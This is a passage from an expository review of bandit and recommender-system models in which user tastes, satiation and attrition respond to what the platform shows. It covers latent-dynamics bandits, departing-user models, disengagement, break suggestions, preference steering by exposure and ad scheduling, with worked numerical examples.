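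Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, replace the window with a hidden state that never quite forgets. The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers, the action $u_t$ is a list of $p$ features between $-1$ and 1, and

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{reward} = u_t^{\top} C x_t + \text{noise}.$$

The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ are all unknown, and the learner never sees the state. The only restriction on the dynamics is that the influence of old actions dies away.

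Suppose there is a single feature, with $+1$ for loud music and $-1$ for quiet, and that $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1$. If $C = 1$, a listener enjoys more of what they have been hearing. Loud music all day then earns a reward that tends to 2, and alternating loses reward. If $C = -1$, the listener wants a change, so that alternating earns about 0.67 per round and loud music all day earns $-2$. The same model therefore covers acquired tastes and boredom, and the learner has to find out which it is dealing with. (It has no base reward, unlike a rebounding arm. The first item played gives 0 on average, and all enjoyment comes from how later items relate to earlier ones.)

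Pairs of actions contribute to the total, as in rebounding bandits, but pairs of different items now count too, and their contributions can be positive or negative. Choi and colleagues show that finding the best sequence is NP-hard even if the learner knows the matrices. Their learner plays random actions for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds, estimates how strongly actions $1, 2, 3, \dots$ rounds apart interact, then uses an approximate method to find one long sequence and commits to it. With an exact method, its regret against the best fixed sequence would be of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms.

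Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, reduced the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$. They ignore the effect of actions more than $m$ rounds old and divide the horizon into blocks of $m + L$ rounds. The learner uses only the rewards from the last $L$ rounds of each block, because the previous block still influences the first $m$. Repeating the best block is nearly as good as playing the best sequence. A block's reward is linear in about $p^2 m$ unknown numbers, so choosing a block is an ordinary linear bandit problem. The learner picks the block with the highest upper confidence bound and updates its estimates afterwards. This method improves on the earlier rate because it keeps learning throughout and doesn't need a long stretch of random actions.

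The method must find the block with the highest bound each time, and the proof assumes that it can do so exactly. In one of the paper's simulations, each block has 44 rounds with eight possible actions in each, which gives about $10^{40}$ possible blocks. Slower forgetting also makes the regret bound larger, by a factor of 14 to 26 if the hidden state loses 5 percent per round instead of half. Both papers test their algorithms only on invented systems, where the new algorithm collected more reward than the old one.

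The regret rates in the table leave out logarithmic factors, except in the second row.

| Model | What the learner estimates | Comparator | Regret | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leqi and colleagues | Base reward, strength and fading of satiation | Best plan for the next $w$ rounds | $\sqrt{K}\,T^{2/3}$ | Simulated |
| Mintz and colleagues | Effect and starting state | Best arm at each moment | $\log T$ | Simulated from a trial |
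| *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits* | Effect and starting state | Best arm at each moment | $T^{3/4}$ | Simulated from trials |
| Choi and colleagues | All the dynamics | Best fixed sequence | $T^{2/3}$ | Simulated |
| Hwang and colleagues | All the dynamics | Best fixed sequence | $\sqrt{T}$ | Simulated |

### How much variety is worth

If enjoyment fades with exposure and returns gradually, a service that maximises total enjoyment will vary what it plays, by an amount determined by the model's parameters. Recommendation services often add a diversity bonus to their objective, but none of these models includes one.

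The arm in the first table gives a reward of 2 when played without a break. But each play also lowers the rewards of later plays by $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$ in total, so another play adds only 1 overall. The service should therefore interrupt the run now and then for any alternative worth more than 1, whereas the greedy policy switches only for one worth more than 2. If nothing else is worth more than 1, the plan that maximises reward is to play the same thing forever, even though the listener enjoys it a third less than at the start.

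A service has to know the satiation parameters to get this right. If it has only ever played the arm without breaks, its records show a steady reward of about 2, the same as for an arm that the listener never tires of and that always gives 2. An ordinary bandit algorithm would estimate the same value for both arms and have no reason to alternate between them. Alternating gives a sixth more reward than playing either arm all the time, but the service can find this out only by resting the first arm and coming back to it.

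Listeners choosing for themselves have an advantage because they can tell what they are in the mood for without playing it. The service observes rewards only for what it plays and has to infer the rest from a model, whose parameters may differ between listeners. (How well such curves fit people's actual ratings and listening records is a separate question.) In these models, a wrong estimate reduces enjoyment for a while, but the listener stays, recovers, and keeps reporting rewards. A real listener who has heard the same genre 93 times in a row may instead cancel the subscription.

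## How should a system choose when a bad choice may make the user leave?

When a bad recommendation can drive a user away, the number of recommendations the system gets to make depends on its own choices. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) models this with users who arrive one after another. Each user belongs to one of a few types, which the system can't see. The system recommends a category of content, such as economics or sport, and the user clicks with a probability that depends on the category and the user's type. A user who clicks stays for another recommendation. A user who doesn't click may leave for good, with a probability that also depends on category and type. The reward is the number of clicks, and the horizon $T$ is the number of users rather than the number of recommendations.

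### Clicks over a user's lifetime

Suppose all users are of the same type. They click on a certain category with probability $p$, and when they don't click they leave with probability $\ell$. If the system always recommends this category, a user is still there after any one recommendation with probability $1-(1-p)\ell$. The expected number of clicks $V$ over the user's lifetime therefore satisfies

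$$V = p + \big(1-(1-p)\ell\big)V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{p}{(1-p)\,\ell}.$$

If a category has a click rate of 0.6 and users who don't click leave with probability 0.5, it earns an average of $0.6/(0.4 \times 0.5) = 3$ clicks per user. A category with a click rate of 0.5 and a leaving probability of 0.1 earns $0.5/(0.5 \times 0.1) = 10$. The greedy policy recommends the first category because its click rate is higher, and users leave after an average of 5 recommendations, compared with 20 for the second.

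A category's $V$ is the number of clicks it earns per unit of leaving risk. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that with one type of user, the best policy always recommends the category with the highest $V$. Each user leaves only once, so a mixture of categories earns a weighted average of their $V$ values, which can't exceed the highest one. As with the Gittins index, the system can score each category separately.

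To learn the best category, the system can treat each user as one pull of a category and the user's lifetime clicks as the reward. A few users stay for a very long time, so the algorithm needs larger confidence bonuses than usual for categories it has tried only a few times. Its regret against the best policy is then of order $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ over $T$ users and $K$ categories.

### Users of unknown type

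In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner loses one reward when an experiment fails, but it can use what it learned in the next round. If users leave at their first missed click, the system can't use what it learns from a miss to choose better for that user. Any user who is still there has clicked every recommendation so far, so the system's plan for a new user is a fixed list of recommendations that ends at the first miss.

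Ben-Porat and colleagues solve this case for two types and two categories. If both types prefer the same category, the system should always recommend it. If they prefer different categories, and each type is more likely than the other to click on its favourite, the system should choose one category at the start and never switch. For example, a click on sport makes it more likely that the user is a sports fan, which is a reason to keep recommending sport.

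Switching categories can help when one type of user clicks more on every category. Suppose users of type $x$ click on category 1 with probability 0.5 and on category 2 with probability 0.4, while users of type $y$ click with probabilities 0.28 and 0.39. Type $y$ makes up 60 percent of users, so category 2 is the better start. But each click makes it more likely that the user is type $x$, and type $x$ prefers category 1. The best plan is to recommend category 2 six times and category 1 from then on.

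Always recommending the same category gives linear regret in this example, but the loss per user is tiny. Always recommending category 2 gets about 0.65 clicks per user, and switching adds about 0.000017. Fewer than 4 users in 1,000 click six times in a row, so hardly anyone sees the switch.

With two user types and two categories, the best plan switches category at most once, which makes learning manageable. Few users stay long, so the system only has to consider switching points up to order $\log T$. It treats each of these plans as an arm and runs the same algorithm as before. Its regret against the best plan for users of unknown type is of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave open what happens with more categories, or when users of unknown type sometimes stay after a missed click.

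### Planning with only aggregate data

Privacy rules can leave a service with statistics about groups of users but no history for the person it is serving. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, study this case for any number of user types and categories. The system knows how common each type is and how likely each type is to like each category. Every user leaves after the first recommendation they dislike. The system has nothing to learn about the population, so the difficulty is in planning what to recommend.

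If the system believes that the user is of type $m$ with probability $b(m)$, and the user likes a recommendation from category $k$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$b'(m) = \frac{b(m)\,P(k,m)}{\sum_{m'} b(m')\,P(k,m')},$$

where $P(k,m)$ is the probability that type $m$ likes category $k$.

In one of their examples, which one can read as a choice between metal and pop, half the users are metal fans. They like a metal track with probability 0.95 and a pop track with probability 0.79. The other users like metal with probability 0.1 and pop with probability 0.81. If a user likes a metal track, the probability that they are a metal fan rises from 0.5 to 0.905, but if they like a pop track, it stays at about 0.5. The greedy policy plays pop because a random user likes it with probability 0.8, compared with 0.525 for metal. The table gives the expected number of likes per user.

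| Policy | Metal fans | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pop (greedy) | 3.76 | 4.26 | 4.01 |
| Always metal (best) | 19.00 | 0.11 | 9.56 |

The best policy more than doubles the average, but it loses 90 percent of the other users at the first track. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average "social welfare" and prove that the best average can exceed the greedy policy's by an arbitrarily large factor.

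They also prove that the best plan settles on one category after finitely many recommendations. The proof assumes that any two types differ in how much they like each category, that every type has a single favourite, and that no type is certain to like any category. While the user's type is uncertain, every like under the best plan raises the expected number of further likes by at least a fixed amount. That expected number can't exceed a fixed limit (19 in the example), so the type can be uncertain for only a limited number of rounds. When one type is nearly certain, the best recommendation is that type's favourite. The belief must pass through uncertainty to move from near-certainty about one type to near-certainty about another, so the plan can switch categories only finitely many times.

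The theorem gives no useful estimate of how long this takes. In simulations with ten categories, uncertainty about the type fell roughly geometrically, starting in the first rounds.

Because the plan is a fixed list, everyone who stays long enough ends up with the same category. Users who like something else leave, which can make it look as if the service has learned what each user likes.

Keinan and Ben-Porat compute the plan by *branch and bound*, which builds lists of recommendations step by step and discards those that can't be optimal. For each partial list, the planner calculates an optimistic value, which assumes that the system will learn the user's type as soon as the list ends. It also calculates the value of continuing with the best single category, which it can achieve. In the example, always playing metal is worth 9.56. A plan that starts with pop is worth at most 10.03, so the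 planner can't discard it yet. One step later, the limit is 8.77 for plans that start with two pop tracks and 8.52 for plans that start with pop and then metal. Both are below 9.56, so the planner discards every plan that starts with pop.

They compared this planner with SARSOP, a general solver for decision problems with hidden states. Both methods find the best plan to the same precision, so the tests compared only computing time. On random problems, the new planner was faster with few categories, or with as many categories as types, but slower when categories far outnumbered types. It was also faster at every size on problems built from a million film ratings by 6,040 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. These tests used average ratings as the probabilities of a like and assumed that users leave after a dislike, so they don't show how people actually leave.

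### When users can come back

In both models, a click or a like is the system's reward and also keeps the user there. A platform that earns money from advertising may have to choose between revenue and keeping the user. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, give each piece of content separate effects on revenue and on the user's satisfaction. Accumulated satisfaction determines the probability $f$ that an active user opens the app in the next round. A user who is away returns with probability $(1-c)f$, where $c$ measures the *friction* of coming back. At $c=0$, being away doesn't change the probability, and at $c=1$, users who leave never return.

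Calvano and colleagues show that the problem is equivalent to one in which the user never leaves and the app's discount on future revenue depends on the user's satisfaction. If extra revenue always lowers satisfaction in proportion, and $f$ takes only a few values, the best policy is either to bring satisfaction to one of the levels at which $f$ jumps and hold it there, or to show the most profitable content until the user leaves.

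Users can be worse off when they are free to come and go. In one of the paper's examples, satisfaction starts at 0, and the user opens the app with probability 0.6. Above some higher level, taken here to be 4, the probability is 0.99. The user quits if satisfaction falls below 0. Content that leaves satisfaction unchanged earns 1 unit of revenue, and each extra unit of revenue lowers satisfaction by one unit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the app's total discounted revenue is as follows.

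| App's policy | Users return freely ($c=0$) | Users never return ($c=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep satisfaction at 0 | 6.40 | 2.17 |
| Raise satisfaction to 4 at once, then hold it | 5.91 | 5.17 |
| Take as much revenue as possible at once | 5.00 | 5.00 |

If users return freely, the app keeps them at the lower level, because a user who is away today will probably be back soon. If users who leave never return, the app gives up some immediate reward to please them. Over the first 100 rounds, these users use the app about 63 times on average, compared with 60 times for users who can return freely.

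The effect depends on users already being fairly engaged. Raising the probability of use from 0.6 to 0.99 is worth 3.51 to the app when users return freely and 7.00 when they never return. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 is worth 3.60 when users return freely but only 0.95 when they never return, because most of the users it pleased would soon leave anyway.

Calvano and colleagues also study an app that serves $N$ users in turn without knowing how satisfaction affects their use. With three kinds of content, the app's regret is of order $\sqrt{N}$ against the best single policy for all users. With a continuous range of content, they guarantee this rate only against half of what that policy earns.

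### Suggesting breaks

A platform can also lose engagement by being too engaging. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, describe a user by a rate of visits $v$ and a level of interest $z$ between 0 and 1. Good recommendations make visits more frequent, but only while interest lasts, and consumption wears interest down. The platform answers a share $s$ of visits by suggesting a break instead of an item. The equations are those that ecologists use for predators and prey, with visits as the predators and interest as the prey:

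$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -a v + b\,z\,v\,(1-s), \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = g\,z(1-z) - h\,z\,v\,(1-s).$$

Here $a$ is the rate at which the habit of visiting fades, $b$ the pull of the recommendations, $g$ the speed at which interest recovers, and $h$ the speed at which consumption uses it up. Visits and interest first rise and fall in cycles, with visits collapsing some time after interest has run out. They then settle at

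$$z = \frac{a}{b(1-s)}, \qquad v = \frac{g}{h}\cdot\frac{1-z}{1-s}.$$

Suppose $b = 4a$ and $g = h$. Without breaks, interest settles at 0.25 and the visit rate at 0.75. If the platform suggests a break on half of all visits, interest rises to 0.5 and the visit rate to 1. This is the highest rate, because the best share of breaks is $1 - 2a/b$, which is one half here. If $b$ is less than $2a$, the recommendations are too weak for overuse to be a problem, and the platform should never suggest a break.

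The gain depends on what counts as engagement. Saig and Rosenfeld count visits, which rise by a third in the example, but the number of items the user consumes, $v(1-s)$, falls from 0.75 to 0.5. A platform that earns money per item would therefore not suggest breaks, even though breaks double the user's interest.

One algorithm chooses how often to give each user a break, using predictions of how often that user would visit. In tests on simulated users built from two real datasets, it did much better than policies based only on immediate engagement, and often about as well as the best possible schedule. The simulated users tire and recover in much the way the model assumes, so the tests don't show whether real users would come back more often.

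### A retention experiment at a job platform

Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, tested a policy for keeping users on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service. Recruiters on the service see a ranked list of candidates and message the ones they like. The existing ranking put the candidates most likely to lead to a match first, so popular candidates received many messages and everyone else received few. In past data, users with few recent matches were much more likely to leave, while further matches made little difference to whether users who already had several would leave.

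The new policy raised the ranking of users who had received fewer than three recent messages if they had a reasonable chance of a match. The increase was smaller for users who already appeared near the top of many lists. From 10 November to 8 December 2025, the researchers randomly assigned about 3,000 recruiters to each policy. They counted users as lost if they had been active in the four weeks before the test but did not log in during it.

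About 20,400 users were shown to recruiters under the new policy and 20,900 under the old one. The odds of leaving were 4.3 percent lower under the new policy (odds ratio 0.957, $p = 0.128$), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many users were shown to recruiters in both groups, which makes the comparison less clear. Among the roughly 12,600 users shown to recruiters in only one group, the odds ratio was 0.948 ($p = 0.223$). The reduction was larger among users whom recruiters had rarely seen before, as the researchers had hoped, but it wasn't significant in any subgroup. They found no sign that more companies left.

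The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the policy keeps users. It is even weaker evidence that the policy helps them, because a user who found a job and stopped logging in would count as lost.

### Does the threat of leaving protect users?

A platform may treat some users badly even when they can leave and its only reward is the number of likes. In the metal example, users who prefer pop leave almost at once, which spares them more metal but still leaves them without pop. The platform accepts the loss of these users because metal fans give it more likes.

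The threat of losing a user also constrains the platform less when the user's behavior hardly depends on how well the platform treats them. Calvano and colleagues prove that an app will keep a user's satisfaction above a given level most of the time if the user is valuable enough. The value their proof requires is inversely proportional to how sensitive use is to satisfaction at that level. They also show that when satisfaction is extremely high or extremely low, showing the most profitable content next is close to optimal. At both extremes, one more bad experience barely changes the probability that the user returns, so the threat gives little protection to the most loyal users or to those who have nearly given up.

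Users can also lose something by leaving. Suppose a listener would get a benefit of 10 a month from a rival service, but would lose the equivalent of 4 a month by giving up their playlists and recommendations. Their current service can then lower its benefit to just above 6 without driving them away. The threat of leaving protects the listener only against reductions larger than what they would lose by switching, and a service can increase that loss by making it harder to cancel.

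The lifetime-clicks formula contains the same weakness. Suppose users click on each of two games half the time. After a missed click, they leave the first game with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.05, because quitting the second makes them restless. The formula gives 10 clicks for the first game and 20 for the second, so the system recommends the second. A low leaving probability counts in a game's favour whether users stay because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop. (Economic models of habit and withdrawal costs explain why someone might stay without enjoying it.)

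Habit also weakens the threat of leaving if it brings people back. In Calvano and colleagues' example, the app invests in its users when those who leave never return. If habit reliably brings them back, the app earns more by keeping users at the lower level of satisfaction.

The threat of leaving protects users only if they leave when they would be better off elsewhere and the platform can't easily replace them or win them back. Records of who left aren't enough to check the first condition, because they don't include how well off the users who stayed would have been elsewhere.

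In the departing-bandit models, a user's type also never changes, so the platform can keep only the users its content already suits. An earlier version of Keinan and Ben-Porat's *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) lists preferences that depend on past recommendations as an open problem. With such preferences, a platform could also keep users by changing what they like.

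## What does maximising engagement do to a user whose tastes respond to exposure?

A platform may get more engagement by changing users' tastes than by serving the tastes they arrived with. It could keep showing a user something they are indifferent to until they enjoy it, and then get higher ratings. Whether this works depends on how tastes respond to exposure. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives an equation for each of three effects from experimental psychology.

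### The psychological evidence

*Mere exposure* is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. *Operant conditioning* is the tendency to repeat behavior that brought a good result and avoid behavior that brought a bad one. *Hedonic adaptation* is the return of happiness to its usual level some time after a change for better or worse. The table lists the effect sizes that Curmei and colleagues found in the studies closest to recommendation.

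| Effect | What people saw or heard | Change in their rating |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Images of made-up products | +0.2 on a 7-point scale per extra exposure |
| Mere exposure | The same, with attention drawn to the product's unfamiliarity | +0.03 on a 7-point scale per extra exposure |
| Hedonic adaptation | A sticker on an everyday object, over three days | −4.5 on a 100-point scale |
| Hedonic adaptation | An image, in six views of ten seconds | −1.75 to −7.75 on a 100-point scale |
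| Hedonic adaptation | A song, from ten seconds in to one minute in | −15 on a 100-point scale |
| Hedonic adaptation | A painting, in three views of 15 seconds | −12 on a 100-point scale |

The mere exposure effect has the most evidence, including a 1989 review of about 200 studies. But many of those studies used stimuli that meant nothing to the viewer, such as Japanese characters shown to people who can't read Japanese.

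*Discovery Dynamics* (2022) describes a meta-analysis of 268 exposure curves in which liking typically rises with repeated exposure and then falls. According to *Headlines win elections*, the mere exposure effect is reliable at about ten exposures and can reverse for some stimuli, especially at 30 or more. In *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (2015), Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues found that repeated exposure made people like neutral and mildly pleasant smells more, but did not change their ratings of unpleasant or very pleasant ones.

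The evidence on operant conditioning is the hardest to apply. In the most relevant experiment, people chose between two online shops, and a significant share responded to differences in things like price and delivery time. Responding to such incentives doesn't show that their tastes changed. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that their model must assume that reinforcement changes preferences as well as behavior.

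### The three update rules

A user's taste at time $t$ is a list of numbers $\pi_t$, one for each feature of the content, and each item has a matching list $v$. The user's rating of an item is the inner product $\langle \pi_t, v\rangle$ plus noise. To compute it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. After the platform shows item $v_t$, mere exposure changes the taste to

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(v_t - \pi_t).$$

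The user's taste moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards each item the platform shows, whether or not the user likes it. The effect of past exposures fades at a constant rate, as in rebounding bandits, but here exposure makes similar items more enjoyable instead of less.

Under operant conditioning, the change depends on how surprising the experience was:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t - \pi_t\big), \qquad s_t = \arctan(r_t - \bar r_t).$$

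Here $r_t$ is the current rating and $\bar r_t$ is an average of past ratings that gives older ones less weight. The taste moves towards $v_t$ if the item was better than expected, which makes $s_t$ positive, and towards $-v_t$ if it was worse.

The formula printed in the paper has $\bar r_t - r_t$ inside the arctangent, which is the wrong way round. It would make a pleasant surprise negative and push the user away from the item. The paper's text says the opposite, and so does its account of the simulations, in which surprise is positive when a user who expects 0 gets something they like. (The paper also says that the arctangent stays between −1 and 1. It can reach about 1.57, which makes no difference when $\gamma$ is small.)

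Bad surprises change the user's taste more than good ones in this model. Suppose the taste and the item are both $(1, 0)$, so the rating is 1, and $\gamma = 0.1$. If the user expected 0.5, the surprise is positive, but the taste doesn't move because it already matches the item. If the user expected 1.5, the surprise is equally large but negative, and the taste shrinks by about 9 percent.

Hedonic adaptation pulls the user towards a fixed baseline taste $\bar\pi$:

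$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t + \gamma\,(\bar\pi - \pi_t).$$

The content doesn't appear in this equation, so it implies that a user already at the baseline would never tire of a song. But the experiments in the table measured people tiring of the song or painting in front of them, which is closer to satiation, so they only weakly support the equation.

### Converting a user

Suppose a user's taste is $(1, 0)$ and the platform can show item $a = (1, 0)$ or item $b = (0, 2)$. The user's first rating would be 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Tastes follow the mere-exposure rule with $\gamma = 0.1$, and there is no noise.

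If the platform always shows $a$, the taste stays where it is and the platform collects 1 per round. If it always shows $b$, the taste after $n$ exposures is $(0.9^n,\ 2(1 - 0.9^n))$, and the user rates $b$ at

$$4\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

The ratings from showing $b$ are 0, 0.4, 0.76, 1.08, 1.38, 1.64 and 1.87 over the first seven rounds, and they tend to 4. They add up to 5.26 after six rounds and 7.13 after seven, compared with 6 and 7 from showing $a$. A platform that maximises total ratings over seven or more rounds will therefore convert the user to $b$ rather than serve the user's original taste. If tastes move a tenth as fast, with $\gamma = 0.01$, conversion gives the higher total from 62 rounds.

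The greedy policy would show $a$ forever, so its short-sightedness protects the user here, but this protection is fragile. After three showings of $b$, the user rates $b$ at 1.08 and $a$ at 0.73, and the greedy policy shows $b$ from then on. A learning algorithm that tries $b$ three times in a row just to measure it changes the user's tastes enough to make $b$ the better choice.

In the long run, the user's original taste doesn't matter under this rule. Someone who sees the same item repeatedly ends up with a taste equal to that item's vector, so the long-run rating is the vector's squared length, which is 1 for $a$ and 4 for $b$. No schedule has a higher long-run average than repeating the item with the longest vector, because the taste becomes a weighted average of the items shown. A platform with a long enough horizon would therefore show that item to every user.

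Hedonic adaptation weakens this pull but may not stop it. If the user's baseline is $(1, 0)$ and adaptation is a tenth as strong as exposure, the long-run rating of $b$ is 3.64 instead of 4. Showing $b$ forever earns a higher long-run rating than showing $a$ forever unless adaptation is at least three times as strong as exposure.

Real people's tastes are probably harder to change. In the model, exposure raises liking as readily for items a user dislikes as for items they are indifferent to, whereas repeated exposure did not increase liking for the unpleasant smells. Liking in the model also keeps rising towards its limit, but in the meta-analysis it eventually fell. A real platform that kept showing $b$ might bore users before the rating reached 4.

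### What happened to simulated users

Curmei and colleagues simulated users under each rule, both with 1,000 items described by two features and with 5,000 items described by eight. The recommender estimated the user's taste from noisy ratings alone. Giving it the true taste didn't change the overall patterns.

Under mere exposure, the greedy policy settled on one item and the user's taste converged to it, just as when the platform deliberately repeated a single item. With random recommendations, the taste stayed around zero, with no strong liking for anything. *Softmax* rules, which choose each item with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated rating, produced results between these two, and the user's taste wandered through the space of items. The more a softmax rule favoured highly rated items, the stronger the taste became and the higher the ratings were.

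Under operant conditioning, the greedy policy made the user's interest rise and collapse in cycles. The user likes the first item more than expected, so their taste moves towards it and the next rating is higher still. Expectations eventually catch up, and a little noise is then enough to make an experience disappointing. The taste shrinks and ratings drop. Expectations are an average of past ratings, so they fall more slowly, and the user keeps being disappointed until they have lost interest in everything. Once expectations have dropped far enough, some item exceeds them by chance and a new cycle starts.

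Curmei and colleagues knew of no psychological evidence for such cycles. They suggested that the model may be wrong, for example in giving bad surprises a much stronger effect than good ones, and that ratings on a real platform could settle the question. Hedonic adaptation on its own brought every user back to their baseline whatever the recommender did. Combined with the other effects, it kept users' wandering or cycling tastes closer to their baseline.

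They did not fit any of the three models to platform data or claim that the models would fit. The step size of 0.1 in the simulations, at which seven exposures replace about half of a user's old taste, is illustrative, not measured. The models also treat seeing an item as consuming it.

### A recommender that improves both metrics by moving tastes

Platforms often measure both a recommender's engagement and the diversity of its recommendations, so that it can't do well by showing each user the same thing repeatedly. In these simulations, engagement is the average rating, and diversity is the entropy of the items consumed, which is highest when the user consumes every item equally often.

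If a user's tastes are fixed, more variety lowers engagement, because it means showing things the user likes less. Curmei and colleagues recall a proof that, in this case, no rule has higher entropy, a measure of variety, than a softmax rule with the same level of engagement.

They then constructed a *persistent* recommender, which works like softmax but considers only items in the direction the user's estimated taste has just moved. If the user has drifted slightly from folk towards country, it recommends items further in that direction. It did worse than softmax when tastes were fixed, but with mere exposure it had both higher engagement and higher diversity.

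In a simplified example, there are four genres, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the user starts at $(1,0)$. If the user's taste is fixed, playing all four equally often gives an average rating of 0, since the user loves one genre, hates the opposite one and is indifferent to the other two. With mere exposure and $\gamma = 0.1$, the platform can play the first genre for 50 rounds, then the second for 50, and so on around the circle. This gives an average rating of about 0.8 in the long run, because the user comes to like each genre while it is playing. The entropy over the whole period is the same in both cases.

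Judged by the user's original taste, the second schedule is still worth 0. It also gives the user little variety at any given time, which the entropy of a long record doesn't reveal. So if engagement and diversity both rise, the recommender may have found more things that the user likes, or it may have shifted the user's tastes until they liked more things. To tell these apart, a platform would also have to measure how far tastes have shifted. Curmei and colleagues add that an algorithm that steers tastes in practice might be harder to spot than theirs, where the steering is written into the rule.

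(A change of taste may be welcome, as when a listener grows to love opera. Whether these equations describe changes in preferences at all is a separate question.)

### When to show advertisements

Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, use the same three effects to decide how many ads to show in a session of length $T$, and when. If the ads appear at times $t_0 \le t_1 \le \dots \le t_n$, the reward from ad $i$ is

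$$R_i = B(i) - \gamma \sum_{j<i} \delta^{\,t_i - t_j}.$$

The first term, $B(i)$, depends only on how many ads came before and represents the combined effect of mere exposure and hedonic adaptation. It is concave, so extra ads add less and less. In the second term, every earlier ad lowers the reward of the current one by an amount that fades with time, at a rate set by $\delta$ between 0 and 1.

Darmasubramanian and colleagues call this second term "operant conditioning", but they use the phrase to mean annoyance or satiation, and acknowledge that psychologists use it more broadly. The term includes no surprise or reinforcement. It is the same penalty per pair that repeated pulls incur in rebounding bandits.

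For a given number of ads, the total of the $B(i)$ is fixed, so the best schedule minimises the sum of $\delta^{\,t_i - t_j}$ over all pairs. This schedule is unique. It puts one ad at the start and one at the end, and spaces the others evenly in between. The table gives the best times for four ads in a 60-minute session.

| $\delta$ per minute | Best times, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0, 20, 40, 60 |
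| 0.9 | 0, 19.6, 40.4, 60 |
| 0.98 | 0, 10.2, 49.8, 60 |
| 0.99 | 0, 0, 60, 60 |

When memory is short, only neighbouring ads add to each other's annoyance, and even spacing keeps them all apart. When memory is long, every earlier ad in the session still counts when the next one appears. The annoyance from a pair then falls almost linearly as the gap between them grows, so the best schedule maximises the sum of the gaps between all pairs. Moving an ad in the first half towards the start increases this sum, because the ad gets closer to the few ads before it and further from the many after it. Moving an ad in the second half towards the end does the same. Putting two ads together adds little annoyance, since with $\delta = 0.99$ a simultaneous pair contributes 1 and a pair ten minutes apart contributes 0.90.

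With $\delta = 0.98$, the best schedule for four ads causes only about 3 percent less annoyance than even spacing. The cluster of ads at the end also depends on ignoring everything after $T$. If the user comes back an hour later, the closing ads will still be fresh in their memory when the next session's opening ads appear.

The paper cites experiments that give some support to placing ads at the start. In one with 327 participants, ads in the middle caused more anger than ads at the beginning, and another with 129 podcast listeners had a similar result. But people may dislike ads in the middle because they interrupt, and the model has no term for interruption. Darmasubramanian and colleagues tested their schedules only against other schedules inside the model.

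### Learning when the user picks from a menu

The steering example assumes that the platform knows how tastes respond and can make the user consume anything. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) drops both assumptions. In each round, the platform shows a menu of $k$ items out of $n$, and the user picks one with probability proportional to its score. The scores depend on the user's *memory*, which is the share of past choices that went to each item. The platform receives a reward for the chosen item, such as advertising revenue, and these rewards may change arbitrarily over time.

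They prove that no algorithm can have sublinear regret against the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how the scores depend on memory. In their counterexample, good rewards later require an early commitment that can't be undone. Memory covers the whole history, so each new choice changes it less than the one before. After 1,000 choices of the same kind of video, the user has to make 1,000 other choices before that kind's share of memory falls to one half.

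Agarwal and Brown instead compare their algorithm with mixtures of items that the platform can bring about at any time, whatever the user has chosen before. Suppose menus have two items, and some history could push a video's score down to 0.2 while every other item scores 1. From that history, the user picks the video at most one time in six, even if it is on every menu, so no mixture in the comparison can give it a larger share. The algorithm's regret against the best sufficiently diverse mixture of this kind is of order $T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms. That is about 32,000 over a million rounds, far above the ordinary benchmark. The algorithm first learns the scores by keeping the user's choices close to evenly spread, and then adjusts the menus.

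If every item always keeps a high enough score, nearly all very diverse mixtures qualify. Diversity therefore also helps the platform avoid "rabbit holes" from which it couldn't lead the user back. But the guarantee only compares the platform with strategies that need no steering, and regret is measured in the platform's reward, not the user's enjoyment.

Agarwal and Brown (2023), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, let old choices fade from memory, which makes steering possible again. They also assume that an item's score is roughly proportional to its share of memory, so liking grows with familiarity. If video A makes up 20 percent of the user's memory and video B 5 percent, a user offered both picks A about four times in five. The platform can raise A's share by keeping it on every menu next to whatever the user has chosen least. The larger share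 raises A's score, which raises its share further.

With this assumption, the platform can have sublinear regret against almost any mixture of items, including one where the user picks the most profitable item nearly every time. A platform can therefore most easily learn how to steer the users whose tastes are easiest to change. The regret bound is again $T^{3/4}$ at best, when memory lasts about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds. If memory lasts for the whole horizon, the bound is linear, because the platform can't move the user fast enough when rewards change. For arbitrary scores, even approximating the best self-sustaining mixture is NP-hard.

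### Users who push back

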